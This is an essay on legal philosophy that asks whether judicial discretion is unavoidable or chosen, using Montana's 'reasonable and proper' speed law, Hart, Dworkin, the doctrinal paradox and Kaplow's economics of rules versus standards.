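# Whether Justice Is Political by Choice: Judicial Discretion, Rules and Standards, and the Automation of Legal Decisions

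## What does it mean to say that justice is political by choice?

Adjudication means deciding a particular dispute or charge by applying law to facts. Judges, juries, officials, arbitrators and sometimes machines do it. The people who adjudicate usually have a good deal of latitude, and legal theorists have long argued about why. Some think no lawmaker could write laws precise enough to remove that latitude. Others think societies could rely much more on fixed rules but choose not to, which is roughly what it means to call justice political by choice. This view doesn't come from any single author, and how far machines could take over legal decisions depends partly on whether it is true.

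A legislature can forbid driving faster than 55 miles per hour, or it can forbid driving at an excessive speed. The 55-mile limit is a *rule* because lawmakers decide what it forbids before people act, and a court only has to determine how fast the car was going. The ban on excessive speed is a *standard* because police, judges and juries decide what counts as excessive case by case, after people have acted.

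*Discretion* is authority to choose among several outcomes that the law permits. Standards tend to give officials more discretion than rules do, but even a precise rule can leave them a great deal. Philosophy Talk's *Letter of the Law, Spirit of the Law* gives the example of a speed limit of 65 that everyone treats as 70, because traffic police usually ignore the extra five miles per hour. The same police can still ticket a driver they dislike for going 70. A standard, meanwhile, sometimes leaves no real choice. If the law bans driving at an excessive speed, anyone doing 120 past a school as the children come out has broken it on any reading.

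A decision is *political*, as the term is used here, when it depends on a contestable choice between values or interests, whether or not party politics is involved. Setting a speed limit of 55 rather than 70 trades travel time against lives, and people who agree on every fact about road deaths can still disagree about the trade. So rules are political too, but they move the political decision from the courtroom to the legislature.

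Adjudication is *rational*, in an equally limited sense, when stated criteria, applied consistently, determine the outcome. Fining every driver who does 56 mph on an empty desert road at noon is rational in this sense, even though it may be foolish. The claim that justice is political by choice means that courts make contestable choices that stated criteria could have settled beforehand, and that they do so because people want it that way.

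### Montana's "reasonable and proper" speed

Montana has tried both kinds of speed limit. A 1955 statute required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", taking into account traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the road and the view ahead. The federal government later threatened to withhold highway money from states that would not enforce a national limit, and Montana complied by imposing a $5 speeding fine, according to Montana Public Radio's *'I can't drive 55.' Why Montana's speed limits keep increasing* (2023). When the national limit ended in 1995, the state went back to having no numerical limit in the daytime.

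In March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour. The road was dry and had hardly any traffic. The officer thought the speed was unsafe for that stretch and ticketed Stanko, and two juries in turn convicted him. The Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction by four votes to three in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998).

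At oral argument, the state's attorney general could not say what speed would have been reasonable where Stanko was driving, and the roughly 190 patrol officers on the road had no number either. When the question was what speed would certainly be legal for a new car on a dry interstate, on a clear day with light traffic, the answer was "it depends". The majority held the speed provision void for vagueness, a constitutional doctrine under which courts strike down criminal statutes that invite arbitrary enforcement or do not make clear to ordinary people what they forbid. It objected partly to where the political decision was being made, because the statute delegated "the basic public policy of how fast is too fast" to police, judges and juries.

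Chief Justice Turnage replied in dissent that other drivers had apparently understood the provision for forty-three years, but the national limit supplied a number for some of those years. Justice Regnier had the better point. The road had frost heaves, steep hills and farm entrances, and the officer had testified that at 85 Stanko could not have stopped for an obstruction beyond a crest. A standard can be clear enough about driving 85 on that road even if it is hopelessly vague about driving 70 on the interstate.

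The legislature soon returned to numerical limits. The Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (1999) set a limit of 75 miles per hour on rural interstates, and the Montana Code Annotated (2023) sets it at 80. The 2023 code also keeps a standard that requires drivers, even below the limit, to slow to whatever speed is "reasonable and prudent" for the traffic, visibility, weather and road.

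### Three explanations and what they predict

A state might leave the speed of its traffic to the judgement of 190 officers because nobody can do better. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of road, weather and vehicle, and they may not have decided how much risk to accept to save time. If this is the reason, discretion should exist in every legal system, rich or poor, and be most common where circumstances vary most. Attempts to abolish it should also fail, either because discretion removed from one office reappears in another or because the new rule produces results that its own drafters reject.

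A different explanation for discretion is the work that rules require. Lawmakers could write the rule, but somebody would have to study the roads, agree on the numbers and keep them up to date. That work is worthwhile when the same question arises thousands of times a year, and much less often when it arises once a decade. If this explanation is right, rules should be most common where cases are frequent and alike, and discretion should shrink as it becomes easier to gather information and draft rules.

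Another possible explanation is that people prefer discretion, even when lawmakers could easily afford to write a workable rule. If so, discretion should survive where a good rule is available and cheap. It should also vary between fields, and between countries with similar budgets, because preferences can differ. Falling costs should do little to reduce it.

The economist Robin Hanson, who suspects that people like discretion because they expect it to favour them, offers some possible examples in *Who Likes Simple Rules?*. Britain's National Health Service chooses treatments by their estimated cost per quality-adjusted year of life, which Hanson thinks Americans would not tolerate. In many European countries the government works out what each citizen owes in tax, but in the United States too many people oppose the idea. These are quick impressions, and neither is a clean test. Britain pays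 for health care very differently from the United States, so the two countries differ in more than taste. The tax example is mostly about who calculates the tax, since the tax code is a set of rules either way.

Hanson's example from academic life comes closer to supporting the preference explanation. Departments tell new professors to publish enough papers in good journals, but refuse to say how many is enough or which journals are good. It would be easy to write down a number. But a commenter beneath the essay challenges Hanson to name a simple measure of professors' performance that nobody has yet gamed. This is a serious objection, because a rule that is easy to write may still not work.

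Montana could easily have set a daytime speed limit. Truck News' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits* reports that it was the only state without one for cars, though it already had night limits of 65 mph on interstates and 55 on two-lane highways. Neither impossibility nor cost explains very well why it had no daytime number. Montanans may have preferred discretion, but the $5 fine suggests that they simply disliked driving slowly. In Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*, the head of the state's traffic safety bureau said that the missing limit had attracted people who wanted to see how fast their vehicles could go. Evidence of a preference for discretion would be drivers who turned down a generous limit, say 80, because they would rather trust an officer's judgement. The standard that still applies beneath today's maximum speeds does fit the impossibility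 explanation, because no single number suits both a dry road and an icy one.

People may also prefer judicial discretion only because they think an adequate rule is impossible to write. For example, a voter might want judges to keep their discretion because every rule the voter has seen gets some cases badly wrong. A cleaner test of whether people value discretion itself would offer them a rule that reached the same outcomes as a good judge, at no extra cost, and ask whether they still wanted the judge. Real evidence rarely separates the two motives this clearly.

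### Hart's questions

In November 1956, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, then visiting Harvard, gave a paper to a faculty discussion group that distinguished between having to accept discretion and choosing to accept it. Scholars mostly believed the text was lost until Geoffrey Shaw found copies in the files of two Harvard professors. It was published in 2013.

Hart's *Discretion* (1956) opens with five questions. Hart first asks what discretion is, then why and in what circumstances we "in fact accept or tolerate discretion" in law. He asks separately, "Must we accept discretion or tolerate discretion, and if so, why?" The last two questions concern the values that discretion threatens or promotes, and how to get more of its benefits and less of its harm.

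The claim that we accept discretion is easily confused with the claim that we must. We may accept it because we have to, or accept it even though we do not have to. We may also have to accept some discretion but accept far more than necessary. This last possibility seems to be the most defensible version of the claim that justice is political by choice. No argument about what is unavoidable can refute it, because such an argument establishes only a minimum and does not explain why we accept as much discretion as we do.

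Hart argued mainly that discretion is unavoidable, because lawmakers are partly ignorant of future facts and partly undecided about their own aims. Lacey points out in *The Path Not Taken* (2013) that most of Hart's essay addresses what discretion is and whether we must accept it, the two questions that belong to legal philosophy. Why we do accept it is more naturally a question for social science, and which values it serves is one for moral and political philosophy. Hart made only brief remarks on the social-scientific question. He is therefore a good authority for the view that some discretion is inevitable, but a poor one on why a given legal system has as much as it does.

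Hart also meant something narrower by "discretion" than mere authority to choose. *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* (Shaw, 2013) reconstructs his argument, which places discretion between whim and the application of a clear rule. Neither ordering a martini because one likes martinis nor picking a knife over a spoon to sharpen a pencil is an exercise of discretion. Hart's model case is a young hostess deciding whether to lay her best silver knives, which are beautiful but heavy and blunt, when a guest is an old judge with shaky hands. She can list the considerations and give reasons for her decision, but no principle determines how much weight each consideration should get.

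The Montana majority found the same feature in the speeding statute, which listed factors but did not specify how to weigh them. The majority considered this a constitutional defect, at least where a driver faced criminal punishment, while Hart thought it a normal part of discretion and compatible with the rule of law so long as officials reasoned responsibly. A decision can therefore fall short of rational adjudication in the strict sense without being arbitrary. Hart called the arguments in such cases "rational without being conclusive".

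Hart also distinguished discretion that lawmakers grant openly, as when they let an agency fix railway rates, from discretion that arises tacitly, when a rule meant to settle every case turns out not to settle the one at hand. He traced both kinds to the same human limits. Lawmakers grant discretion openly when they can see at the outset that their foresight will fail. A deliberate grant is therefore not enough by itself to support the preference explanation, because it does not show that anyone wanted discretion for its own sake.

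### Whose choice?

The people who make up a "society" may prefer different things. Montana's legislators rejected a speed-limit bill in 1997. By the end of that year 265 people had died on the state's roads, the most since the early 1980s, and Deseret News reported growing support for fixed limits. In December 1998 four judges struck the standard down. Weeks later the attorney general, whose office had defended it in court, was preparing to ask the legislature for numerical limits. It is hard to say what Montana as a whole preferred in 1998, or even whether it had a single preference.

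In any field of law, the groups involved can have different interests. A legislator who votes for a vague statute may escape blame for an unpopular choice. Judges keep authority under a standard that they would lose under a rule, and lawyers have more to argue about. A litigant may want whichever form wins the case. Voters seldom face the question. Any one of these groups might preserve discretion without the others wanting it, and it could persist even if nobody wanted it. *Why Crime Discretion?* (Hanson, 2019) lists those who can in effect let an offender off: police officers and their bosses, prosecutors and theirs, judges, juries, governors, presidents and prisons. Probably nobody chose how much discretion they have in total.

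A deliberate social choice requires that people with authority to decide had a workable rule before them and rejected it because they wanted discretion. The 1997 vote meets the first condition. It meets the second only if the legislators wanted discretion, and not just fast roads. The survival of the 1955 statute is weaker evidence, since a law can stay on the books because nobody gets round to changing it. Hart's phrase "accept or tolerate" covers such inertia, but "by choice" does not.

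### Explaining discretion and justifying it

In a conversation published by the Prindle Institute (2025), the philosopher Barry Lam discusses a police officer and a child who, after a week without eating, had stolen about $3.20 worth of bread, peanut butter and milk for himself, his mother and his four-year-old brother. It is hard to hear the story and wish that the officer had to enforce the law. Lam's book *Fewer Rules, Better People* defends discretion on the ground that people on the spot can use their knowledge of particular circumstances. Econlib's *Few Rules Better People Where Lam Falls Short* credits this insight to the economist F. A. Hayek.

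This argument that discretion is good may well be right, but it does not explain why police officers have discretion. They might have it because cases like the hungry child's moved legislators and voters, or equally because no police force has the resources to arrest everyone who breaks a law. Likewise, if Hanson is right that people support discretion because they expect favours from it, that explanation is unflattering, but it does not show that a system without discretion would treat the child any better.

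## Could legal decisions be made fully rational?

The best-known version of the argument that some discretion is unavoidable is in Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart begins the seventh chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, by observing that nobody can govern a large society by giving each person separate orders, so lawmakers have to address whole classes of people and acts. They can do this by example, like a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to watch, or they can put the rule into words.

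The example leaves the boy with a lot to work out, such as whether it matters which hand he uses or where he puts the hat afterwards. Hart thought people exaggerate how much more certain a rule stated in words is. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle or roller skates count. General words have plain cases, on which nearly everyone agrees, and borderline cases, which share some features of the plain ones and lack others. Hart called this uncertainty at the borders *open texture*. Rules of interpretation can reduce it, but they too consist of general words and have borderline cases, so a judge eventually has to decide whether the new case is enough like the plain ones in the ways that matter.

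Hart's next argument is meant to show that language is only part of the problem, so longer definitions would not solve it. It relies on two handicaps of lawmakers that he had described in 1956, ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim. The second follows from the first, because lawmakers have not decided what they want in cases they did not foresee. If a child brings an electric toy car to the park, for example, a judge cannot settle the case by asking what the people who wrote the ban had decided. They wanted peace and quiet, and were willing to give up cars, buses and motorcycles to get it, but they never considered whether they would also give up the child's fun. Somebody has to choose between quiet and play for the first time, and that choice makes the original aim a little more definite.

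The argument depends mostly on this second step. Dajović points out in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited* that Hart later accepted that a rule's obvious or agreed purpose can settle a case its words leave open. If everybody knew that the park ban was meant to prevent exhaust fumes, the electric toy would be allowed in. But a rule's purpose can't settle a case if the purpose itself is incomplete.

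Hart also wrote as though the lawmaker had a single mind, but members of a legislature want different things. Dorf (2003), in *Legal Indeterminacy and Institutional Design*, argues that complexity and moral diversity often make it impossible to agree on specifics. This is a weaker kind of impossibility than Hart's, because a majority can always vote for a number that the minority opposes, as legislatures do when they set speed limits.

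### Would complete rules be desirable?

Hart added that we should not want a rule that settles every case in advance, even as an ideal. This claim depends on the same two handicaps, so it is not a separate reason for discretion. Hart imagined a world with a finite number of features, in which lawmakers knew every way the features could combine. Lawmakers there could specify everything beforehand, and he did not object to that. He objected to complete rules in our world because we would have to write them "in the dark".

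Yet the handicaps alone do not establish Hart's conclusion. A town council that knows nothing about the future can still ban everything with wheels and a motor. The ban then clearly covers the toy car, and no judge has to consider the children who play with it. Hart admitted that lawmakers can settle questions this way. He called this formalism, in which judges apply the rule alone, whatever the consequences in the case. He objected that it forces us to apply the rule to cases we would have wanted to exempt. But this objection rests on a value judgement that it is better to wait and decide the toy car case well than to settle it now and perhaps badly. Nearly everyone would make that judgement about an ambulance, but some people might reasonably prefer to have a clear rule about toy cars in advance.

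Hart thought that every legal system compromises between certainty and leaving questions open, and that some systems at some periods sacrifice too much to certainty while others sacrifice too little. He also thought the right compromise depends on the subject. A flat ban on killing works because few circumstances could outweigh a life, and lawmakers can list most of them, such as self-defence. A fixed rule also works for which side of the road to drive on, because the choice hardly matters so long as everyone drives on the same side. Reasonable care is much harder to reduce to a rule. For example, drivers should stop, look and listen where they expect traffic, but perhaps not if a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital.

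### How much of the law is indeterminate?

The law is indeterminate when the legal materials do not single out one correct outcome. Hart believed that judges faced indeterminacy in a large and important field, but that determinate rules still guided most of life. Legal realists thought it went much further, and held that facts, values and policy shape judges' decisions as well as legal rules do. The realist Felix Cohen wrote in 1931 that every judicial decision is a choice between rules that fit all the past cases equally well but give opposite results in the present one. Karl Llewellyn, another realist, observed that the maxims courts use to interpret statutes often support opposite answers to the same question.

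Leiter Reports' *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis* (2024) gives a more modest version of the realist argument. Lawyers and judges accept several ways of interpreting the same statute or precedent as legitimate, and these can conflict. On this version, indeterminacy arises mostly in appellate cases.

The critical legal studies movement, which flourished in American law schools in the 1970s and 1980s, made bolder claims. Its members often argued that every legal rule has a counter-rule. Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, reproduces Duncan Kennedy's example from contract law. Suppose two parties change their contract so that one owes more and gets nothing in return. For that reason, courts will not enforce the change. But they may enforce it if they find that the parties implicitly cancelled the old contract and made a new one with the harsher terms. A judge can use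 the first doctrine if she thinks one side bullied the other, and the second if she doesn't. According to *Nine Takes on Indeterminacy, With Special Emphasis on the Criminal Law*, the critical scholar Mark Kelman thought even easy criminal cases are indeterminate when examined closely.

Solum's reply to the claim that judges can justify any result in any case starts with cases that have only one possible outcome. If the novelist Gore Vidal sued for slander over the first paragraph of Solum's article, he would have to lose, because the paragraph does not slander him. Similarly, a homeowner who eats ice cream in private breaks no law. A single counterexample, however trivial, is enough to disprove the claim.

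Solum then distinguishes indeterminate law from *underdeterminate* law, two ideas that critics tended to confuse. He compares all the orders a judge could conceivably issue in a case with the subset that a lawyer could square with the law. The law is determinate if that subset has one member, indeterminate in the extreme sense if it includes every order, and underdeterminate if it excludes some orders but leaves more than one. For example, the United States Constitution requires a president to be at least thirty-five. One critic argued that the real principle might be maturity, so that a court could admit a precocious thirty-four-year-old. Solum answers that even this strained reading would exclude an immature eleven-year-old.

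The philosopher of law Ken Kress also argued in *Legal Indeterminacy* (1989) that easy cases are too common for the radical claim to be true. Kress added that a legal system might be legitimate even where its law is indeterminate.

Some critics granted that lawyers can predict the easy cases but credited this to judges' shared background and ideology, not to legal doctrine. Solum thinks these critics need to explain how background and ideology make decisions predictable, since a simple alternative is that judges try to stay within the law as they understand it. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't show that the critics are wrong. Experiments can test the two explanations more directly.

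Solum and Kress clearly refute the claim that the law is always indeterminate, but this matters less to people who go to court. If the law excludes a thousand absurd orders but permits judgment for either side, the litigants are no better off than if it had excluded none. Litigated cases are especially likely to be of this kind, because people tend to settle or give up when they know who would win. Both camps can therefore be right about the cases they had in mind, since most conduct falls under clear law but a good share of what appellate judges decide does not.

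### Right answers in hard cases

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepted that many cases are hard but thought they still had right answers. He argued that the law contains principles as well as rules. His best-known example is a man who murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The rules on wills did not bar a murderer from inheriting, but the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought that a judge in a hard case should look for the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with superhuman ability and patience, who could do this perfectly.

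Reynolds, in *Dworkin as Quixote*, explains that in Dworkin's early work this meant judges had no discretion. Businessmen and generals have discretion because nobody is entitled to any particular decision from them, but a party to a lawsuit is entitled to the correct decision, even when it is difficult to find. Dworkin later distinguished between weak and strong discretion, and allowed judges only the weak kind. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, retells Dworkin's example of a lieutenant who orders a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has only weak discretion, because he must use judgement but has a standard to follow. He would have strong discretion if the lieutenant told him to take any five men he liked.

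Reynolds objects that Dworkin changed the meaning of "discretion". Legal dictionaries and hundreds of American decisions describe judicial discretion as judgement under legal principles, while Dworkin attacked something closer to a licence to follow personal preference. Shiner doubts that the sergeant is a good model for judges, because no lieutenant tells a court of appeal to pick as it pleases when it reasons from its own earlier decisions. Hart's hostess was not choosing her knives on a whim either, so part of the dispute is about what "discretion" means. There is still a real disagreement about whether the reasons always favour one side.

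If Dworkin was right, the law would permit only one outcome in each case and judges would have no discretion, but most of people's worries about how judges decide would remain. Judges would still disagree, and even one who had reached the right answer could not prove it to the others. To find the principles that best justify the law, a judge also has to take sides on contestable values, so the decision would still be political in the sense used here. Nor would it be rational adjudication in the strict sense, because nobody would have stated the criteria and their weights beforehand.

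In *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, Capps (2025) tentatively defends a similar conclusion without Dworkin's premise that moral principles are necessarily part of the law. The question has practical consequences. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the United States Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to government agencies about ambiguous statutes, partly because, it reasoned, every statute has a "single, best meaning". If some statutes have no best meaning, the case for letting an agency choose is stronger.

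Capps's most interesting evidence is that authorities in Virginia and New York disciplined judges for deciding cases by tossing a coin. If the law really leaves close cases open, it is hard to see what these judges did wrong. One might answer that they had a professional duty to choose the morally best outcome. Capps replies that this duty is itself part of the law, so if it determines the outcome, the law did not leave the case open, and if it doesn't, tossing a coin was harmless.

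This dilemma is avoidable because a judge can have a legal duty to weigh the reasons even if they might not favor either side. A judge who flips a coin instead of weighing them deserves a reprimand for that alone. If the judge had first weighed everything honestly and found no reason to prefer either side, flipping a coin would seem undignified but not obviously worse than any other way of choosing.

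### Values without a common measure

Whether one side always outweighs the other depends on what judges are weighing. Two values are *incommensurable* if there is no common scale on which to measure them. Capps discusses a test that American courts use for voting rules, in which judges weigh the burden on voters against the state's reasons. Suppose that a county short of staff shortens its polling hours. Opening from 6:00 a.m. to 9:00 p.m. is clearly acceptable, and opening from 6:00 to 6:01 a.m. clearly isn't. Somewhere in between, neither side may seem to outweigh the other. They don't seem exactly equal either, because then one extra minute of voting would settle the matter, which is hard to believe.

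Some philosophers conclude that there is a middle zone in which the options are "on a par", or cannot be compared at all. If so, a judge in that zone has no right answer to find. Others, called epistemicists, think that the balance tips at an exact minute but we don't know which. Capps finds this at least plausible. A middle zone doesn't remove the oddity of a single minute making all the difference, because the zone has two edges and a single minute would have to make a difference at each. Adding zones to blur those edges creates more edges.

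This is a good argument against treating the middle zone as obvious, but it supports rational adjudication less than it might seem to. Capps notes elsewhere in the article that if someone tells you to guess which number from one to twenty a machine has picked, there is a correct answer, but the instruction doesn't guide you to it. A hidden tipping minute is not quite as bad, because a judge can make an educated guess, and Capps thinks this is enough for the law to guide the decision. But two careful judges can guess differently, and nobody can check either guess. A legislature that wrote "polls close at eight" would give more guidance, whichever theory of value is true.

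Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, saw another obstacle in the structure of some disputes. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he called a dispute *polycentric* if each part of the answer depends on all the others, like a spider's web in which a pull on one strand changes the tension everywhere. His example was a woman who left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and another painting more, so a court cannot decide who gets each painting separately.

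In a trial, each side presents proofs and arguments for a decision in its favour. Fuller argues that this works badly when there are thousands of possible divisions and each affects people who may not be in the room. His argument is about courts, so it doesn't rule out other rational procedures. The museums could toss a coin for first pick and then take turns choosing. This would settle the matter by stated criteria, though it might not give the public the best two collections.

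### The doctrinal paradox

Courts with several judges would have a problem even if every judge were perfectly rational. The American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem, now known as the *doctrinal paradox*. Suppose three judges hear a case in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
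|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly from their own findings. The court finds by two votes to one that there was a valid contract, and by two votes to one that the defendant broke it. Under the law, these two findings together make the defendant liable. But only Judge A finds both, so if the judges vote on the result, the defendant wins by two votes to one.

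The court can settle the case by adopting a voting rule. If it votes on each element and draws the conclusion, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think the defendant should win. If it votes only on the result, the defendant wins, but the court cannot give a majority's reasons for the decision without contradicting itself. Determinate adjudication is therefore possible despite the paradox, but the same judges, with the same opinions about the same facts, reach opposite results depending on the rule, and the contract law they are applying does not specify which rule to use.

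Changing the voting procedure doesn't solve the general problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions linked in this way, no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, treat all the judges alike, treat all the propositions alike, and still guarantee complete and consistent answers from the group. Using a single judge avoids the problem but gives up whatever people hoped to gain from having three.

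### Judging law by welfare alone

Many of these difficulties arise because the law serves several values at once. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, economists at Harvard Law School, proposed in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) that we should assess legal policy only by its effects on people's well-being. Fairness would count only insofar as it makes people better off, for instance because they care about being treated fairly. If this is right, these values can all be measured on one scale, and judges or lawmakers who seem to face incommensurable values just lack information.

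Their main argument is that anyone who gives fairness independent weight must sometimes prefer a law that makes everybody worse off. Suppose all drivers are equally likely to injure someone and to be injured. Under the rule that seems fairer, accidents, precautions and lawyers cost each driver $110 a year, compared with $100 under another rule. If the $110 already accounts for any satisfaction drivers get from living under a fairer rule, choosing that rule leaves every driver $10 worse off and benefits nobody.

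The argument is powerful when everyone is in the same position, but people affected by a law usually aren't. A rule may make tenants better off and landlords worse off, or save a few people from ruin while making millions slightly worse off. To decide whether it increases welfare overall, someone has to decide how much each person's gain or loss should count, and whether to give extra weight to those who are badly off. Kaplow and Shavell deliberately left this open, since their case against fairness was meant to hold for any reasonable way of adding up well-being. Choosing the weights is therefore still a contestable choice between values. A legislature could fix the weights in advance and so make the criterion more rational in the strict sense, but fixing them would be a political decision. It would also still need to know how each rule affects people's lives, so Hart's problem of ignorance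 of fact would remain.

### Determinate and correct

A legal system is determinate if its criteria always fix an outcome, and correct if the outcomes are the right ones. It can be determinate without being correct. If judges decided every civil case for the defendant, for example, their decisions would be determinate but often badly wrong.

Real legal systems have better devices than this for closing gaps. One is the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if neither side makes its case. Capps imagines an ordinance against yellow houses and a house halfway between yellow and orange. The government has to persuade the court that the house is yellow, so if that is neither true nor false, the government fails and the owner wins. If it is unclear who bears the burden, American courts place it by default on the party asking the court to do something. Capps concludes that burdens of persuasion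 fill every gap that critics claim to have found in the law.

On a rival philosophical theory, a borderline yellow house is both yellow and not yellow, and Capps accepts that the government would win under that theory. A judge would therefore have to know which theory of vagueness is right. But a legislature could fix this in one sentence by saying that an owner wins unless the house is clearly yellow. If judges might disagree about "clearly", it could define yellow by wavelength.

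The impossibility argument shows that people with limited foresight cannot have law that is fully determinate and always gives results they can accept. It does not show that determinate law is out of reach, at least for the great majority of cases. The park council could ban everything with a motor and tell judges to make no exceptions, but judges would then have to fine the child with the toy car and the driver of an ambulance. No council would accept the second result, so it would add an exception for ambulances, then perhaps for fire engines, wheelchairs and lawnmowers. Each exception would take time to draft and would add words with their own borderline cases. At some point the council would stop and either accept the remaining bad results or let a judge deal with them. Hart's two handicaps explain why some bad results will always remain, but not how many the council should accept for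 the sake of a clear rule, and two councils with the same foresight could decide that differently.

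## When is it cheaper to leave the law vague?

A council that keeps adding exceptions to its ban on vehicles in the park spends time drafting each one. If it bans only "unsuitable" vehicles instead, it saves that time, but somebody then has to decide case by case what is unsuitable. Louis Kaplow, who later argued alongside Shavell that law should be judged by welfare alone, worked out how to compare the two burdens in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He divided the life of a law into three stages: lawmakers make it, people decide how to act under it, and an adjudicator applies it to what some of them did.

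*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of chemicals in the water supply. A rule would list the substances that nobody may release. A standard would ban the release of hazardous substances and let courts decide which ones qualify. The rule costs more to make, because somebody has to test the chemicals and lawmakers have to agree on the results. The standard usually costs more afterwards, because a factory owner has to predict whether a court will consider a particular solvent hazardous, and both sides in a lawsuit may hire toxicologists. A standard therefore postpones the work of deciding which substances are hazardous, and courts may have to do that work repeatedly.

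Kaplow credits some of this reasoning to earlier writers, including the economist Isaac Ehrlich and the legal scholar Richard Posner. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Ehrlich and Posner asked how precise the law should be to keep its total cost low, including the harm done when it wrongly permits or discourages conduct. They counted bargaining among legislators as part of the cost of making a rule. On this view, the moral disagreement that Dorf sees as an obstacle to specific laws is an expense, though it may be a very large one.

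### The break-even point

Suppose it costs *R* to make a law as a rule and *S* to make it as a standard. Each case then costs *r* under the rule and *s* under the standard. After *n* cases, the rule has cost *R* + *rn* in total and the standard has cost *S* + *sn*. If the rule costs more to make and less to apply, it is the cheaper of the two when

*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose the rule costs $1,000,000 to make and $200 per case, and the standard costs $100,000 to make and $2,000 per case. The rule costs $900,000 more to make but saves $1,800 per case, so it breaks even at 500 cases.

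| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1,010,000 | $200,000 |
| 500 | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 5,000 | $2,000,000 | $10,100,000 |

These figures are invented, and lawmakers rarely know the real ones. Still, the formula shows why a detailed rule makes sense for parking but not for who owns a meteorite that lands on a boundary fence.

The cases have to be alike, or one rule will not cover them. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, points out that when disputes involve many combinations of facts, lawmakers need many rules, while a single standard may cover them all. Five thousand negligence cases a year might include only a handful of any one kind. The cases also have to arise before the rule goes out of date. Korobkin describes a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year and cheap enough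 the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing it will soon be wrong, but a law that requires every precaution worth its cost can stay as it is. If the legislature in the example had to rewrite its rule from scratch every two years while the standard stayed the same, each rewrite would need about 556 cases to pay for itself.

Courts can make a standard cheaper by following their own decisions. Suppose the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments, and a court decides that an apartment without heating is not habitable. If later courts treat the question as settled, nobody has to argue about heating again. The standard now includes a rule about heating, and the first landlord and tenant paid most of the cost of establishing it. This doesn't happen when juries decide, because each new jury has to consider the question afresh. Solomon (2014) notes in *Juries, Social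 Norms, and Civil Justice* that juries give no reasons and their verdicts set no precedent.

How precise a law is may also affect how many disputes reach court. Korobkin expects rules to produce more settlements, since two sides who can predict the outcome have little reason to pay for a trial. But according to Kaplow, a very precise rule can have the opposite effect if it makes the result depend on a fact that only one side knows. If a factory's owner knows what was in its waste pipe and the neighbours can only guess, the two sides will disagree about what the case is worth.

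### What people know when they act

Most people who must obey a law never go to court over it, but some pay for advice on what it requires. Suppose that for every court case, 100 people take legal advice, at $50 each under the rule and $150 each under the standard. The rule then saves $10,000 in advice per court case, on top of the $1,800, so it breaks even after about 76 cases instead of 500.

A standard can also be easier to understand than a rule. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer who wants to dispose of a by-product in a landfill near some houses. If the law permits whatever is reasonable, the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the price of the alternatives. But if the law only requires manufacturers to do what others in the trade do, the manufacturer probably knows the answer already, and reading a complicated rule would take longer. In the example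 above, if advice about the standard were free and advice about the rule still cost $50, each court case would cost $5,200 in all under the rule and $2,000 under the standard, so the rule would cost more however many cases there were.

Kaplow thought the second stage also mattered because people who know the law can act on it. Suppose a factory owner could save $5,000 by pouring a solvent into the river. If it costs $100 to check a list of banned substances, the owner will probably check. If a reliable prediction of what a court would decide costs $20,000, no sensible owner will pay for one, and each will guess. Some will pour harmful solvents into the river, and others will pay to cart away harmless ones. A good list prevents both mistakes, but a bad list is just as easy to look up, so its errors would spread widely.

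But lawmakers can sometimes learn by waiting. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator who doesn't know how much it costs firms to take precautions. If the regulator announces a requirement at the outset, firms know what to do, but the requirement may be badly chosen. Letting firms act first reveals something about their costs, so the regulator can set a more suitable requirement, but firms that guessed wrong then have to pay to adjust. Standards do better in the model when adjusting is cheap and the regulator is very unsure about costs. They do less well when some firms are large, because a large firm can choose its first steps to influence the later requirement. A bank, for instance, might take few precautions to make them look expensive.

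### Timing and complexity

A rule is *over-inclusive* when it applies to cases outside its purpose, and *under-inclusive* when it misses cases within its purpose. The critical scholar Duncan Kennedy gave an example in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976). If the law lets people escape their contracts until they are 21, because the young are immature, it will treat some mature 20-year-olds as children and hold some immature adults to theirs. A standard would let a court ask directly whether the person was mature, but it might not avoid both faults.

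Kaplow thinks this treats two separate choices as one. The first is whether lawmakers settle the content of a law before people act or leave it until afterwards. The second is how many distinctions the law makes. A law settled at either time can make few distinctions or many, as the example of speeding shows.

| | Few distinctions | Many distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Content settled before people act** | 55 mph on every road | A different limit for each type of road, vehicle and weather |
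| **Content settled afterwards** | "Reasonable speed", and the court looks only at the traffic | "Reasonable speed", and the court looks at traffic, brakes, weight, road and view |

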